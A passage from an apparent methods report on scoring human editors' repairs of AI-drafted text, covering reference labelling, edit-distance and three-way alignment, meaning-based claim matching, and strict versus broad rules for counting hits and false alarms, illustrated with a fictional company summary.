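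Other units have no right answer. If the draft says that Norvik had a "strong" year, the annual report may not settle whether it did. The scorer can label such a unit "undecidable" and count it as neither right nor wrong. Peh and colleagues have a similar rule for marking. An uncertain point goes to the test's owner and does not count against the candidate until the owner has ruled.

Annotators shouldn't label a unit "undecidable" just because they dislike it. A dull but accurate sentence counts as right. Sarti and colleagues' guidelines for judging translations include a "neutral" level for wording that is acceptable but not what the evaluator would have chosen.

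The label also depends on which evidence counts. Belikova and Rykov point out that a statement can be true but unsupported by the document it is supposed to summarise. If the AI adds a true fact about Norvik from elsewhere, the scorer needs a rule on whether that is an error. The scorer should set such rules and identify the undecidable units before seeing any edits, then report how many units were left out. Otherwise it would be easy to drop awkward units.

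### Checking the labels

Annotators should label the draft without seeing the final version, because other people's judgements influence their own. Riley and colleagues tested this by adding fake error marks to text in which three annotators had found no errors. Reviewers left 13% of the fake marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German, and one reviewer left 79%. An annotator who can see that the editor changed a claim gets a similar hint that the claim was wrong.

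At least two people should label the units independently, so the scorer can report how well they agree. Raw agreement is misleading when most units are right. If two annotators each call 20% of units wrong at random, they will both call 4% of units wrong and 64% right, and so agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With actual agreement of 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

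Easy non-errors inflate kappa, just as they inflate accuracy. Adding 100 of them raises kappa from 0 to 0.21 for Chodorow and colleagues' chance-level system. Scorers should therefore also publish the underlying counts, including how often the annotators agreed that a unit was wrong.

Finally, someone should recheck the original claim against the source for every apparent false alarm. A scorer would then discover that the editor was right about Norvik's margin. But an audit that looks only at false alarms can only raise the editor's score, and a grammar-correction contest shows how that skews comparisons. According to *The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (2025), the organisers let the 17 competing teams propose alternative answers after seeing the reference corrections, and the original annotator ruled on them. Five teams did so. The winner's precision rose from 46%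 to 62%. Every team's overall score improved, but those that had proposed answers tended to gain most, and one of them climbed from fifth place to third. The organisers advised later researchers to use the original answers because they were fairer.

An audit of repairs can avoid this bias by also rechecking a random sample of the units that editors left alone, and by using each new label to rescore every editor. If the draft's margin of 11.2% turns out to be wrong, an editor who changed it to 10.6% gains a hit, and every editor who left it alone now has a miss instead of a correct rejection.

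## Matching the draft to the final version

The labels show which units of the draft were wrong. To score the editor, the scorer also has to align the draft with the final version and find out what happened to each unit. Software can do this by comparing words if the editor only changed a word here and there, but a person or a language model has to compare meanings if the editor moved or rewrote whole passages.

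### Edit distance and diff tools

The edit distance between two texts, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. To find the distance between the draft "Revenue rose 12%" and the final version "Revenue rose by 21%", a program fills in a table with the draft down the side and the final version along the top.

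| | (start) | Revenue | rose | by | 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(start)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Revenue** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **rose** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **12%** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each cell holds the distance between the draft up to that row and the final version up to that column. The top row only counts insertions and the left-hand column only counts deletions. For every other cell, the program takes the smallest of three numbers:

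- the cell above plus 1, for deleting the draft word
- the cell to the left plus 1, for inserting the new word
- the cell diagonally up and to the left, plus 1 if the two words differ and plus 0 if they match

Where "Revenue" meets "Revenue", the words match, so the program copies the 0 from the corner. Where "12%" meets "by", the diagonal gives 0 + 1 = 1. The answer, 2, is in the bottom right-hand cell.

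The editor may have inserted "by" and replaced "12%" with "21%", or replaced "12%" with "by" and inserted "21%". Any reader can see that the first is what happened, but both take two steps, so counting steps doesn't show which is right.

Diff tools, which programmers use to compare versions of a file, work on a similar principle. Most allow only insertions and deletions, and report runs of kept, deleted and inserted text. A replacement appears as a deletion next to an insertion, so the scorer has to join the two.

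### Why the scorer needs a third text

The scorer needs the draft, the final version and a correct reference text. Comparing the draft with the final version shows what the editor changed, and the reference is needed to judge whether those changes were right. The reference also shows which errors remain in the final version, but the scorer can't tell who made them without the draft. In the Norvik summary, for example, the final dividend and operating margin are both wrong. The dividend error was already in the AI's draft, while the editor introduced the margin error.

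The best reference is the draft with the fewest changes that make it correct. A correct text written from scratch will differ from the draft in many places where the draft was fine. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, measured this effect on 100 sentences that two systems translated from Arabic. Turning the machine's output into the closest of four independent human translations took 49.6 edits per 100 words. When people made a new reference by correcting the output as lightly as they could, the figure fell to 33.5. Most of the drop came from fewer word replacements, presumably because the machine had often chosen an acceptable synonym.

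A scorer could compare the three texts in pairs, but the comparisons may contradict each other. In the example with "by", software might pair "12%" with "by" in one comparison and with "21%" in another. Felice and Briscoe avoid this by aligning all three texts at once.

### Three-way alignment

An alignment places the three texts in rows, one above another, with gaps inserted so that corresponding words share a column. Each column contains three pairs: draft and final version, draft and reference, and final version and reference. Felice and Briscoe score each pair 0 if it is two identical words or two gaps, 2 if it is a word and a gap, and 3 if it is two different words. The sum-of-pairs score is the total over all pairs in all columns, and the best alignment has the lowest score.

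The alignment penalties follow from a few constraints. Matches must have no penalty, and everything else must have a positive one. The mismatch penalty must be larger than the gap penalty, which favours alignments with more matching words. It must also be less than twice the gap penalty, so that gaps line up with each other. To see why, suppose the draft has "debt levels", the reference has "debt" and the editor wrote "borrowing".

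| | Gaps lined up | Gaps not lined up |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | debt / levels | debt / levels |
| Final version | borrowing / – | – / borrowing |
| Reference | debt / – | debt / – |
| Cost with gap 2, mismatch 3 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 4 + 7 = 11 |
| Cost with gap 1, mismatch 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

The left-hand alignment is more useful because it shows that the editor dropped "levels", just as the reference does. It has two mismatches and two gaps, while the other has one mismatch and four gaps. Its total penalty is therefore lower only if the penalty for two gaps is greater than the penalty for one mismatch. With a penalty of 1 for a gap and 2 for a mismatch, the alignments tie.

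The program finds the alignment with the lowest total penalty by filling in a three-dimensional version of the edit-distance table. Each cell holds the lowest penalty for aligning the opening words of all three texts up to a given point in each. The last column of that partial alignment can contain a word from all three texts (one possibility), from two of them (three possibilities) or from just one (three more). The program calculates the penalty for all seven and keeps the lowest. Once the table is full, it traces its choices back to recover the alignment. The scorer then classifies each word by the pattern of matches and mismatches in its column.

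For *k* texts of *n* words each, the table has about *n* to the power *k* cells, and computing time and memory grow in proportion. Three 20-word sentences need about 8,000 cells, and adding a fourth text, such as a second editor's version, raises that to 160,000. For a whole 300-word summary, three texts need 27 million cells and four need about 8 billion. Aligning one sentence at a time keeps the table small, as long as the editor has kept the sentences in order.

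### Grouping changed words into edits

A scorer who works word by word can use the columns directly, but one who marks error spans has to group the changed words into edits, each consisting of a stretch of the draft and its replacement. The same correction can be divided in several ways. For example, changing "has eating" to "was eaten" might be one edit or two. If the reference lists one and the software splits it into two, neither edit matches the reference, even though the repair is perfect.

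In early grammar-correction contests, a correct repair could get no credit because the scorer recorded it as a different edit from the annotator's. *The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* gives the example of a learner who wrote "There is no a doubt". The annotator replaced "a doubt" with "doubt". A system that deleted "a" produced the same words, but a scorer built on the diff tool wdiff gave it zero because the recorded edits didn't match.

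In *Better Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, Dahlmeier and Ng (2012) solved the problem with a scorer called MaxMatch, or M2. It fills in an edit-distance table and collects every shortest route through it into a network, where each link is one step, such as keeping "no" or deleting "a". It then adds longer links that combine neighbouring steps, as long as each contains at least one change and at most two unchanged words. For example, deleting "a" and keeping "doubt" can become the single edit "a doubt" to "doubt". M2 gives any link that matches a reference edit a large negative weight, then picks the route with the lowest total weight, which contains as many reference edits as possible. When Dahlmeier and Ng rescored an earlier contest, one team's count of valid edits rose from 141 to 155.

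However, M2 uses the reference to decide where one edit ends and the next begins, and Bryant, Felice and Briscoe (2017) found in *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* that this inflates scores. If one annotator treated a correction as a single edit and another as two, M2 uses the second version because it yields two correct edits. It also merges wrong edits that are close together, so they count as one. M2 gave higher scores than a scorer with fixed edits for 11 of 12 systems and the same score for the other, and the largest difference was about four points out of 100. For human repairs, the merging is the bigger worry because an editor may introduce only two or three errors in a whole draft, and merging two of them would greatly change the false-alarm rate.

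Bryant and colleagues' tool, ERRANT, divides corrections into edits without using the reference edits. It uses a version of edit distance that gives less weight to replacing a word with another form of it or with another word of the same part of speech. It then applies rules to group neighbouring changes, such as those that turn "wide spread" into "widespread". ERRANT processes the reference in the same way, so it always divides identical corrections identically. The edits it finds match those of human annotators with an F1 score of 80% to 85%.

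*METC* (Matiddi, Drobot and Omelianchuk, 2026) uses a simpler method that does nearly as well. It runs a diff, joins each deletion to the insertion beside it and separates out punctuation. Its edits matched those of two English annotators somewhat less closely than ERRANT's did. But when professional annotators judged the edit boundaries directly, they rated 91% of METC's as good, compared with 94% for both ERRANT and the human reference. Using the same tool on both texts probably matters more than which tool is chosen.

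Fixed units remove most of this problem. However the software divides an edit, it either touches the claim about Norvik's dividend or it doesn't.

### When text moves

Word-by-word alignment copes badly with a change of order. Take a draft that reads "Revenue rose 12% in 2024" and a reference that reads "Revenue rose 21% in 2024". The editor's final version is "In 2024 revenue grew 21%". Ignoring capital letters, the cheapest three-way alignment under Felice and Briscoe's costs has a total of 27:

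| Draft | revenue | rose | 12% | in | 2024 | – | – | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference** | revenue | rose | 21% | in | 2024 | – | – | – |
| **Final version** | – | – | – | in | 2024 | revenue | grew | 21% |

An alignment that matched "revenue" and "21%" would score worse, at 28, because it couldn't also match "in 2024", which appears in all three texts. So the program reports three deletions and three insertions. Word-by-word scoring therefore counts five needless changes and one deletion of the incorrect figure, with no credit for supplying the right one. The editor actually corrected the only error, replaced "rose" with a synonym and moved the date.

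Snover and colleagues designed the translation edit rate for changes like this. It is the smallest number of edits that turns one text into another, divided by the number of words in the target text (or the average number, if there are several targets). An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or shifts a block of consecutive words. A shift counts as one edit however long the block is and however far it moves. To turn the draft into the final version, we shift "in 2024" to the front, replace "rose" with "grew" and replace "12%" with "21%". That is three edits over five words, or 60%. Without shifts, it would take five replacements, or 100%.

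Finding the best possible set of shifts is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for long texts. As a shortcut, Snover and colleagues' program repeatedly makes whichever shift most reduces the remaining edit distance until no shift helps, then uses an ordinary edit-distance table for the remaining edits. It also makes shifts that save only one edit and so gain nothing overall, because the resulting alignments looked more correct. The shifted words must exactly match the words at their destination, so the method helps less when an editor both moves and rewords a sentence.

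The translation edit rate detects the move in the Norvik sentence, but it still counts "grew" and "21%" as equally large changes, because telling a synonym from a correction requires knowing what the words mean. In an example from Snover and colleagues, a fluent translation has an edit rate of 31% even though its meaning is right apart from one missing word.

### Looking up each claim by meaning

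The alternative is to look for each draft claim in the final version. A person, a language model or an entailment model can do this. An entailment model is a program that judges whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. The scorer checks the final version against both the draft's claim and the reference's. If the draft says "Revenue rose 12% in 2024", the reference says "Revenue rose 21% in 2024" and the final version says "In 2024 revenue grew 21%", the final version contradicts the draft and supports the reference, so the editor corrected the claim. If the final version supported neither statement, the editor would have either inserted a different figure or removed the claim.

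*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* uses this kind of lookup to compare doctors' replies with AI drafts. A fine-tuned language model takes one sentence from the doctor's reply and returns the matching content from the draft, or "NO MATCH". *Actionable Feedback* (2026) gives a language model an AI-drafted hospital discharge summary, the clinician's final version and the patient's notes, and has it list each separate edit. The instructions include a warning that clinicians sometimes introduce errors or add things that the notes don't support. The model can check both versions against the notes, so the notes serve much like a reference text.

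A method that takes less work is to match whole sentences by how similar their wording is. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), software paired sentences from AI-drafted medical notes with sentences from the final notes if their similarity was at least 75 out of 100. It treated pairs scoring 97 or more as unchanged and ran a word-level diff on the rest. The 97-point cutoff is reasonable for studying words like "possibly", but risky for figures. "The board proposes a dividend of €0.45 a share, payable to shareholders in May" has nearly 80 characters. Changing €0.45 to €0.54 alters only two of them, so a character-based score would be above 97 and the software would treat the corrected sentence as unchanged.

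Editors also split and merge sentences, which causes problems for scorers that compare texts one sentence at a time. Qiu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Multilingual Grammatical Error Annotation* that ERRANT may produce no result when the sentence boundaries in two texts differ. According to Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2023), in *Grammatical Error Correction*, grammar datasets typically ignore edits that cross a sentence boundary. Looking up claims avoids the problem if the scorer allows more than one match in each direction. When an editor combines the claims about Norvik's revenue and its debt into one sentence, both claims should match that sentence. Under one-to-one matching, one would look deleted. When an editor splits a claim across two sentences, such as "Revenue grew. The increase was 8%", the lookup has to return both.

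Claims that the editor moved are easy to find because the lookup can search the whole final version. But it should return every passage that bears on the claim, not just the first. Suppose the draft gave the wrong dividend in both the opening and closing paragraphs, and the editor fixed only the opening. A search that stopped there would miss the error in the closing paragraph, and the dividend would be recorded as fully corrected.

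Deletions are harder to confirm. "No match" may mean that the editor cut the claim, the model failed to find it, or the final version now implies it. For instance, an editor might replace "Net debt fell" with the debt figures for both years. A person should therefore check each apparent deletion. The scorer also needs to search from the final version back to the draft to find anything the editor added. Looking up the draft's claims in the text of the final version is safer than splitting that version into a second list of claims and matching the two lists. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) found that agreement between such lists varied widely, even when two people followed the same detailed guidelines.

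A full rewrite keeps almost none of the draft's wording, so the two texts can only be matched by meaning. Even a perfect match can't show whether the editor kept the draft's correct claims or never read them. If the editor put the draft aside and wrote a new summary from Norvik's annual report, the summary would still agree with every correct claim in the draft, because both agree with the report.

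### How accurate the lookup is

The closest test comes from radiology, although people wrote the drafts. Verdone, Cardall and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, had GPT-4o compare trainees' drafts of 100 breast-imaging reports with the supervising radiologists' final versions. The model agreed with the majority of four experts in 90.5% of cases on whether the two versions differed in their important findings. Agreement was 78.3% on whether the trainee had misused or left out technical terms. The experts also agreed with each other less on that question, mostly because it was unclear which wording changes mattered clinically.

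These are judgements about whole reports, which are easier than saying what happened to each claim. Verdone and colleagues also excluded pairs with an edit distance of 50 or less, so their results don't show how reliably a model notices a single changed digit, which is often the only change in a repaired figure.

Studies of whether a passage supports a claim are closer to the lookup itself. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a DeepSeek model and two people each judged whether 70 quotations supported clinical claims. The model agreed with one person on 91% of the quotations and with the other on 89%, while the two people agreed with each other on 91%. Both people accepted all 30 of the model's "fully supported" verdicts. In most of the disagreements, the model rated the support as partial and a person rated it as full.

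Other models make different errors. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several models with an annotator who had labelled 102 claims as supported or unsupported, and found 80% to 90% agreement. GPT-5.2 was strict and rejected 12 claims that the annotator accepted. Grok 4.1 Fast was lenient: it accepted 14 claims that the annotator had labelled unsupported and rejected 6 labelled supported. In repair scoring, a strict model will mistake rewordings for changes of meaning, and a lenient one will overlook real changes.

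As with wrong labels, a few matching mistakes can outnumber the real false alarms. If editors reworded 50 correct claims and introduced errors into two of them, a model that wrongly flags one in ten of the other 48 would add about five false alarms to the two real ones.

Locating every difference between two long texts is harder still. In *SwissGov-RSD* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025), people marked differences in meaning between English pages on Swiss government websites and their German, French and Italian versions. Models had to score each word for how far its meaning differed. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.43 with human ones on artificially assembled texts, but only 0.01 to 0.06 on the real pages. Human annotators only reached correlations of 0.44 to 0.65 with each other. The models also tended to miss differences near the end of a document. Comparing across languages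 is harder than comparing two English drafts, and current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so the exact figures are a poor guide to today's performance. The drop from artificial to real texts is still a good reason to test any matching method on drafts that people have really edited.

In practice, a scorer can do most of the matching without a model. In the Norvik summary, 13 of the 20 claims are word for word the same in both versions, so a simple text comparison will match them. Someone should still check that changes to the surrounding text haven't changed what these claims mean. If the editor changes a heading from "2024" to "2023", for example, every figure under it becomes a different claim. The other seven claims are few enough for a person to read. With hundreds of drafts, a model can make the first pass, and people can check everything it marks as a change of meaning and a sample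 of what it marks as unchanged.

### Keystroke logs and tracked changes

Some editing software records each change as the editor makes it, which can provide information that comparing the draft with the final version can't. If an editor cuts a paragraph and pastes it lower down, the log records the move, so nobody has to infer it. In a full rewrite, the log shows whether the editor worked through the draft or deleted it and started again. It can also separate the editor's own changes from those made by a colleague or by automatic spelling correction.

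A log also records edits that the editor later reverses. Suppose the editor changes Norvik's margin from 11.2% to 10.6%, checks the report again and changes it back. The final version shows no sign that the editor doubted the figure. The log is therefore the better source for studying which claims editors doubt and how much doubt it takes before they act, though the final version is enough for judging the summary that investors receive.

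However, logs are a poor basis for counting repairs. Changing "Poland" to "Portugal" takes more typing than changing a dividend from €0.45 to €0.54, though an investor might care more about the dividend. Logs also include typing slips and abandoned phrasings, which the scorer would have to group into edits before counting them. And if the editor pastes in a version rewritten by an AI assistant, the log may show only a single replacement, so the scorer would still have to compare the texts.

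Peh and colleagues keep the two kinds of evidence apart in their test of working with AI. They mark the submitted work on its own, so identical documents get identical marks however the candidates produced them. They do this partly because the recipient sees only the document and the sender is responsible for it. A separate record of the session shows how each candidate used the AI, including what they told it and which data they gave it. A similar division would also work for scoring repairs. The scorer would count outcomes by comparing the texts, and consult the log where a match is unclear or where the question is how the editor worked. The scorer has to arrange for the log in advance, because tracked changes exist only if someone switched them on before the editing began.

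## Sorting units into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections

Most of the sorting is mechanical once each unit has a reference label and a record of what the editor did to it. Disputes arise over units the editor changed, because a change can repair an error, replace it with another, remove it or just reword the sentence around it.

### The three-way table

Chodorow and colleagues drew up a table to score software that corrects learners' writing. It compares what the writer wrote, what an annotator would have written and what the system produced. For edited drafts, the AI takes the writer's place, the reference takes the annotator's and the human editor takes the system's. X, Y and Z in the table stand for any content, since only whether they match matters.

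| Draft | Reference | Final version | Outcome | Example from the Norvik summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | X | Correct rejection | Twelve right claims left untouched |
| X | X | Y | False alarm | Margin of 11.2% changed to 10.6% |
| X | Y | X | Miss | Dividend left at €0.45 instead of €0.54 |
| X | Y | Y | Hit | Revenue growth corrected from 12% to 8% |
| X | Y | Z | Depends on the purpose | Headcount changed from 3,100 to 3,300 instead of 3,400 |

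Only the top four patterns can occur when there are two options, such as a comma or no comma. A headcount has many possible wrong values, so the last pattern, the wrong repair, can also occur. Chodorow and colleagues count a wrong repair as a success if the task is to detect errors. If the task is to correct them, they count it both as a false positive, because the system departed from the writer's text, and as a false negative, because it did not produce the annotator's.

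The table does not specify what counts as a match. A scorer who compares words will count the harmless rewording of "Sales in Asia were flat" as a false alarm, while one who compares meanings will count it as a correct rejection.

Felice and Briscoe extended the table to words that are missing from one or two of the three texts, which adds nine patterns.

| State of the draft | What the editor did | Detection | Correction |
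|---|---|---|---|
| Superfluous word | Left it | Miss | Miss |
| Superfluous word | Cut it | Hit | Hit |
| Superfluous word | Replaced it with another | Hit | Wrong repair |
| Wrong word that needed replacing | Cut it | Hit | Wrong repair |
| Right word | Cut it | False alarm | False alarm |
| Missing word | Supplied it | Hit | Hit |
| Missing word | Supplied a wrong one | Hit | Wrong repair |
| Missing word | Added nothing | Miss | Miss |
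| Nothing missing | Added a word | False alarm | False alarm |

They tally wrong repairs separately so that a pattern counted as both a false positive and a false negative doesn't enter the total twice. The weighted accuracy score they use to rank software gives a weight of 1 to an error left in place, 2 to an unneeded change and 1.5 to a wrong repair.

### Strict and broad scoring

Strict scoring counts only successful repairs as hits and only harmful edits as false alarms, while broad scoring counts any change to a unit as a response. Both rules classify 17 of the 20 Norvik claims the same way.

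| What happened | Claims | Strict scoring | Broad scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error corrected | 3 | Hit | Hit |
| Error changed to another wrong value | 1 | Failed repair, counted with the misses | Hit |
| Error left in place | 1 | Miss | Miss |
| Right claim made false | 1 | False alarm | False alarm |
| Right claim reworded | 2 | Correct rejection | False alarm |
| Right claim left untouched | 12 | Correct rejection | Correct rejection |
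| **Hits** | | **3 of 5** | **4 of 5** |
| **False alarms** | | **1 of 15** | **3 of 15** |

Strict scoring suits the investor, who cares whether the summary is right. Broad scoring is closer to signal-detection theory, in which a person either responds or holds back, so it better measures how readily the editor makes changes. The two rules give separate values for sensitivity and criterion.

Scorers can also mix the rules, often without saying so. Peh and colleagues count corrected errors as hits but any changed true statement as a false alarm, which would give the Norvik editor 3 of 5 and 3 of 15, the worst result of the four combinations. The opposite mixture, which gives 4 of 5 and 1 of 15, is more defensible than it may seem. It treats only changes of meaning as responses, on the reasoning that someone who rewords "flat" as "level with last year" has not judged the claim to be false.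 Any of the four can be defended, but a score is hard to interpret unless the scorer states which one they used.

### Wrong repairs

Under strict scoring, a wrong repair should count against the hit rate but not toward the false-alarm rate. Norvik's headcount, for example, was never one of the right claims. Chodorow and colleagues' double counting would give the editor 2 false alarms out of 15 right claims, although the editor damaged only one of the 15.

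Reporting wrong repairs separately from misses is also useful. The editor who changed 3,100 to 3,300 doubted the right claim but needed a better way of checking it, whereas nothing suggests any doubt about the dividend. *CLEME2.0* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a method for scoring grammar software, separates the two. It divides the numbers of successful, wrong and missed corrections each by the number of errors in the text, so the three shares add up to 100%. For Norvik the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%.

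Their fourth score, for over-correction, is the share of an editor's edits that the text did not need. The Norvik editor made seven edits, three of them unneeded, which gives 43%. This score can be calculated without counting the right units, but it is not very informative for an editor who barely edits. An editor whose only edit was a harmless rewording would score 100%.

A wrong repair may be worse than a miss. Ye and colleagues searched for the best weights to combine their four scores, and chose 0.35 for wrong corrections and 0.15 for missed ones when scoring a whole test set. Felice and Briscoe also weight wrong corrections more heavily, though both sets of weights were designed for ranking software. A human editor's wrong repair may also be worse because colleagues may trust a figure more once they see that someone has changed it.

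An experiment on office chairs shows how easily the scoring of wrong repairs can shift from one rule to the other. Kang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *A dynamic backrest may help accommodate trunk movement*, had 20 adults proofread on three different chairs. They compared an excerpt from a novel with a copy containing altered words, and corrected the copy to match. Each word was a unit. Because only the original wording was right, no change to a correct word could be harmless, so the strict and broad rules gave the same false alarms.

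They did not give the same hits. Kang and colleagues define a hit as an altered word that the participant detected and corrected. When they calculate sensitivity and criterion, however, they also include any correction "applied to the wrong target word". The phrase is ambiguous, but it probably means an altered word that the participant changed to something other than the original. If so, their published hit rate is strict while their sensitivity score uses broad hits, and a reader who tried to recalculate one from the other would get a different answer. (The chairs made no significant difference to the proofreading.)

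### Deletions

If the Norvik editor had cut the incorrect sentence about the dividend instead of leaving it in, the error would be gone, so the simplest rule is to count the deletion as a hit. If investors need to know the dividend, its absence belongs in the separate score for omissions.

Felice and Briscoe's rule is stricter. They count a deletion as a successful correction only if the reference also deletes the word, and otherwise as a wrong repair. This makes sense for grammar, where deleting a misspelled verb leaves a broken sentence. It suits factual claims less well, because a summary can omit most of them. Their rule is still the better choice for a document that needs every item, such as a list of a patient's medicines.

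Scoring that credits editors for deleting wrong claims should also penalize them for deleting correct ones. An editor who erased the whole Norvik summary would remove all five errors. If strict scoring then treated the 15 correct claims as undamaged, because a missing claim can't be false, a blank page would get a perfect score.

Scorers should therefore count deleting a right claim as a false alarm by default, even under strict scoring, because it is a form of under-reliance. They can make an exception if the same information appears elsewhere in the final version, or if they marked the claim as dispensable before seeing any edits. Without these exceptions, the rule penalises people for shortening a wordy draft, which is much of what editors do. For example, the eye surgeons who edited AI-drafted answers mostly made cuts.

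### Hedges

An editor who doubts a claim but can't check it may soften it. For example, an editor might change "The dividend is €0.45 a share" to "The dividend is expected to be around €0.45 a share" when the company has declared €0.54. The new sentence still misinforms the reader. The edit should count as a failed repair under strict scoring, but as a hit under broad scoring because the editor acted on the error.

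A hedge is acceptable if the hedged sentence is true according to the source. If a draft states that a new pump design "reduced" breakdowns, but the source reports only that breakdowns fell after the design was introduced, "may have reduced" is the correct repair. If the draft's claim is already correct, adding "about" to a rounded figure does no harm. But "Norvik may have opened two service centres" casts doubt on something the annual report states outright, so strict scoring should treat it as a false alarm.

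A scorer might give half a hit for hedging an error, because the warning helps the reader. This works only if hedging a correct claim counts as half a false alarm. Otherwise an editor could add "reportedly" to all 20 claims and score 2.5 hits out of 5 without checking any of them against the annual report.

### Errors in added text

The editor may also add a false claim, such as that Norvik expects its margin to recover next year, when the annual report makes no such forecast. Felice and Briscoe would count each needless word as a false alarm. That rule doesn't work with a fixed list of claims, because the forecast was not one of the 15 right claims, and an editor who added 20 false sentences would have a false-alarm rate above 100%.

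It is better to report added errors separately, as a number per draft, unless the addition changes an existing claim. For example, if the editor adds "its first ever" to the sentence about service centres, and Norvik already had some, a correct claim has become false and the scorer should record an ordinary false alarm.

### Harmless edits

Harmless edits are common enough to determine an editor's score. The best evidence comes from two studies of translation students. The translation systems date from around 2016, so the studies are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about machine translation. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, had five students correct a machine translation of a short BBC text from English into Finnish. The instructions asked students to keep as much of the machine's text as possible and fix only errors of meaning, grammar, spelling and punctuation.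 The researchers then judged whether each edit was correct and whether it was necessary.

| | Necessary | Unnecessary | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 377 | 235 | 8 |
| **Incorrect** | 20 | 36 | 3 |

The students also left 1,036 words unedited, 36 of which were wrong. With the mixed cases left out, the hit rate is 87% (377 out of 433) under strict scoring and 92% under broad scoring. The false-alarm rate depends far more on the scoring rule, rising from 3% under strict scoring to 21% under broad scoring. These rates are approximate, partly because the counts include words the students inserted, which were not units of the draft.

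The students differed roughly as signal detection theory predicts. The student who changed the fewest words (89) accounted for more than half of all overlooked errors. The student who changed the most (169) made the most edits that were both unnecessary and incorrect (17). But the student who changed the fewest words made the second most of these edits (seven), so reluctance to edit does not fully explain that student's results.

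The follow-up shows that harmless edits can depend on the draft as much as on the editor. Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin (2019), in *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections*, gave the same text to 33 students. Each student edited nine sentences from a neural translation system, nine from a statistical one and nine from a rule-based one, and the researchers rotated which system supplied which sentences. Their counts give these approximate rates:

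| Translation system | Hits, strict | Hits, broad | False alarms, strict | False alarms, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 91% | 96% | 1.7% | 22% |
| Statistical | 90% | 95% | 1.5% | 18% |
| Rule-based | 85% | 90% | 1.8% | 35% |

The strict false-alarm rate hardly varies between systems, while the broad rate is twice as high for the rule-based system as for the statistical one. Much of the gap comes from pronouns. Finnish verbs show who is acting, so a writer can often leave out "I" or "you". In the 31 places where the English subject was a pronoun of this kind, the rule-based system included it every time, the neural system four times and the statistical system five times. Students deleted many of these pronouns, which may have improved the style but did not correct any errors.

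The same people therefore look much more willing to edit when the draft is stilted. Broad false-alarm rates are useful for comparing editors who worked on the same draft, but a difference in rates between drafts may only reflect how well each draft was written.

Harmless edits might still be counted against the editor because, as Koponen and colleagues point out, they take time and increase the risk of introducing an error. In their data, 148 of the 2,317 unnecessary edits, or about one in 16, were also incorrect. This is a reason to report harmless edits as a drawback, but strict scoring already counts the incorrect ones.

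Whether an edit is unnecessary also depends on the instructions. The machine translated "you" sometimes as singular and sometimes as plural, and students who made it consistent made unnecessary changes by the standards of light editing. Consistency would matter more in a full edit. Even with shared guidelines, pairs of researchers agreed less often on whether an edit was necessary (90%) than on whether it was correct (95%). The scorer should therefore give editors and annotators the same written brief, stating whether style is part of the job.

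### Noticing an error and acting on it

The scoring records a miss whether an editor overlooks an error or notices it and leaves it in. It would not distinguish the eye surgeon who knowingly left the hair-washing advice unchanged from a colleague who skipped that line.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) recorded people's opinions of an AI's output separately from what they did about it. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's score and reasoning for each quality, rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that its scores had been altered.

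If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. But they revised their own ratings almost as often where the AI was right (17%) as where it was wrong (21%). Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings.

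The scores that experts could revise were their own, made before they saw the AI's, so this result doesn't show that people see errors and fail to fix them. An expert who gave a video 4, saw the AI give it 1 and disagreed was right to leave the 4 alone. The rate at which the AI's planted errors misled experts is more informative. Of the ratings that experts revised after seeing a planted error, 17% moved towards it, which is about 11 of the 312 ratings in total.

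An edited draft reverses the situation, because the text on the page is the AI's and doing nothing keeps the error. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often editors knowingly leave errors in place, but its method of asking for a separate verdict is worth borrowing. The Norvik editor could mark every claim they doubted, whether or not they changed it. A mark beside the unchanged dividend would show that the editor had noticed a problem, while no mark would suggest that the claim had seemed fine. However, asking for marks may make people check more carefully than they normally would.

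### The reasons behind an edit

The four outcomes record what happened to a unit, and an editor can reach any of them for a bad reason. An editor who stops reading after the first page gets a correct rejection for every accurate claim on the second. An editor who dislikes the paragraph about Norvik's new plant and rewrites it from the annual report scores a hit by replacing "Poland" with "Portugal", perhaps without noticing that the draft was wrong.

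A lucky correction is as good as a deliberate one for the investor, but the difference matters if the score is supposed to describe the editor's judgement. Strict scoring is especially likely to overstate that judgement. An editor who ignored the draft and wrote an accurate summary of the same facts would have five hits out of five and no false alarms. Broad scoring gives some protection because it counts all 20 claims as changed. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are then both 100%, which shows no ability to tell right claims from wrong ones.

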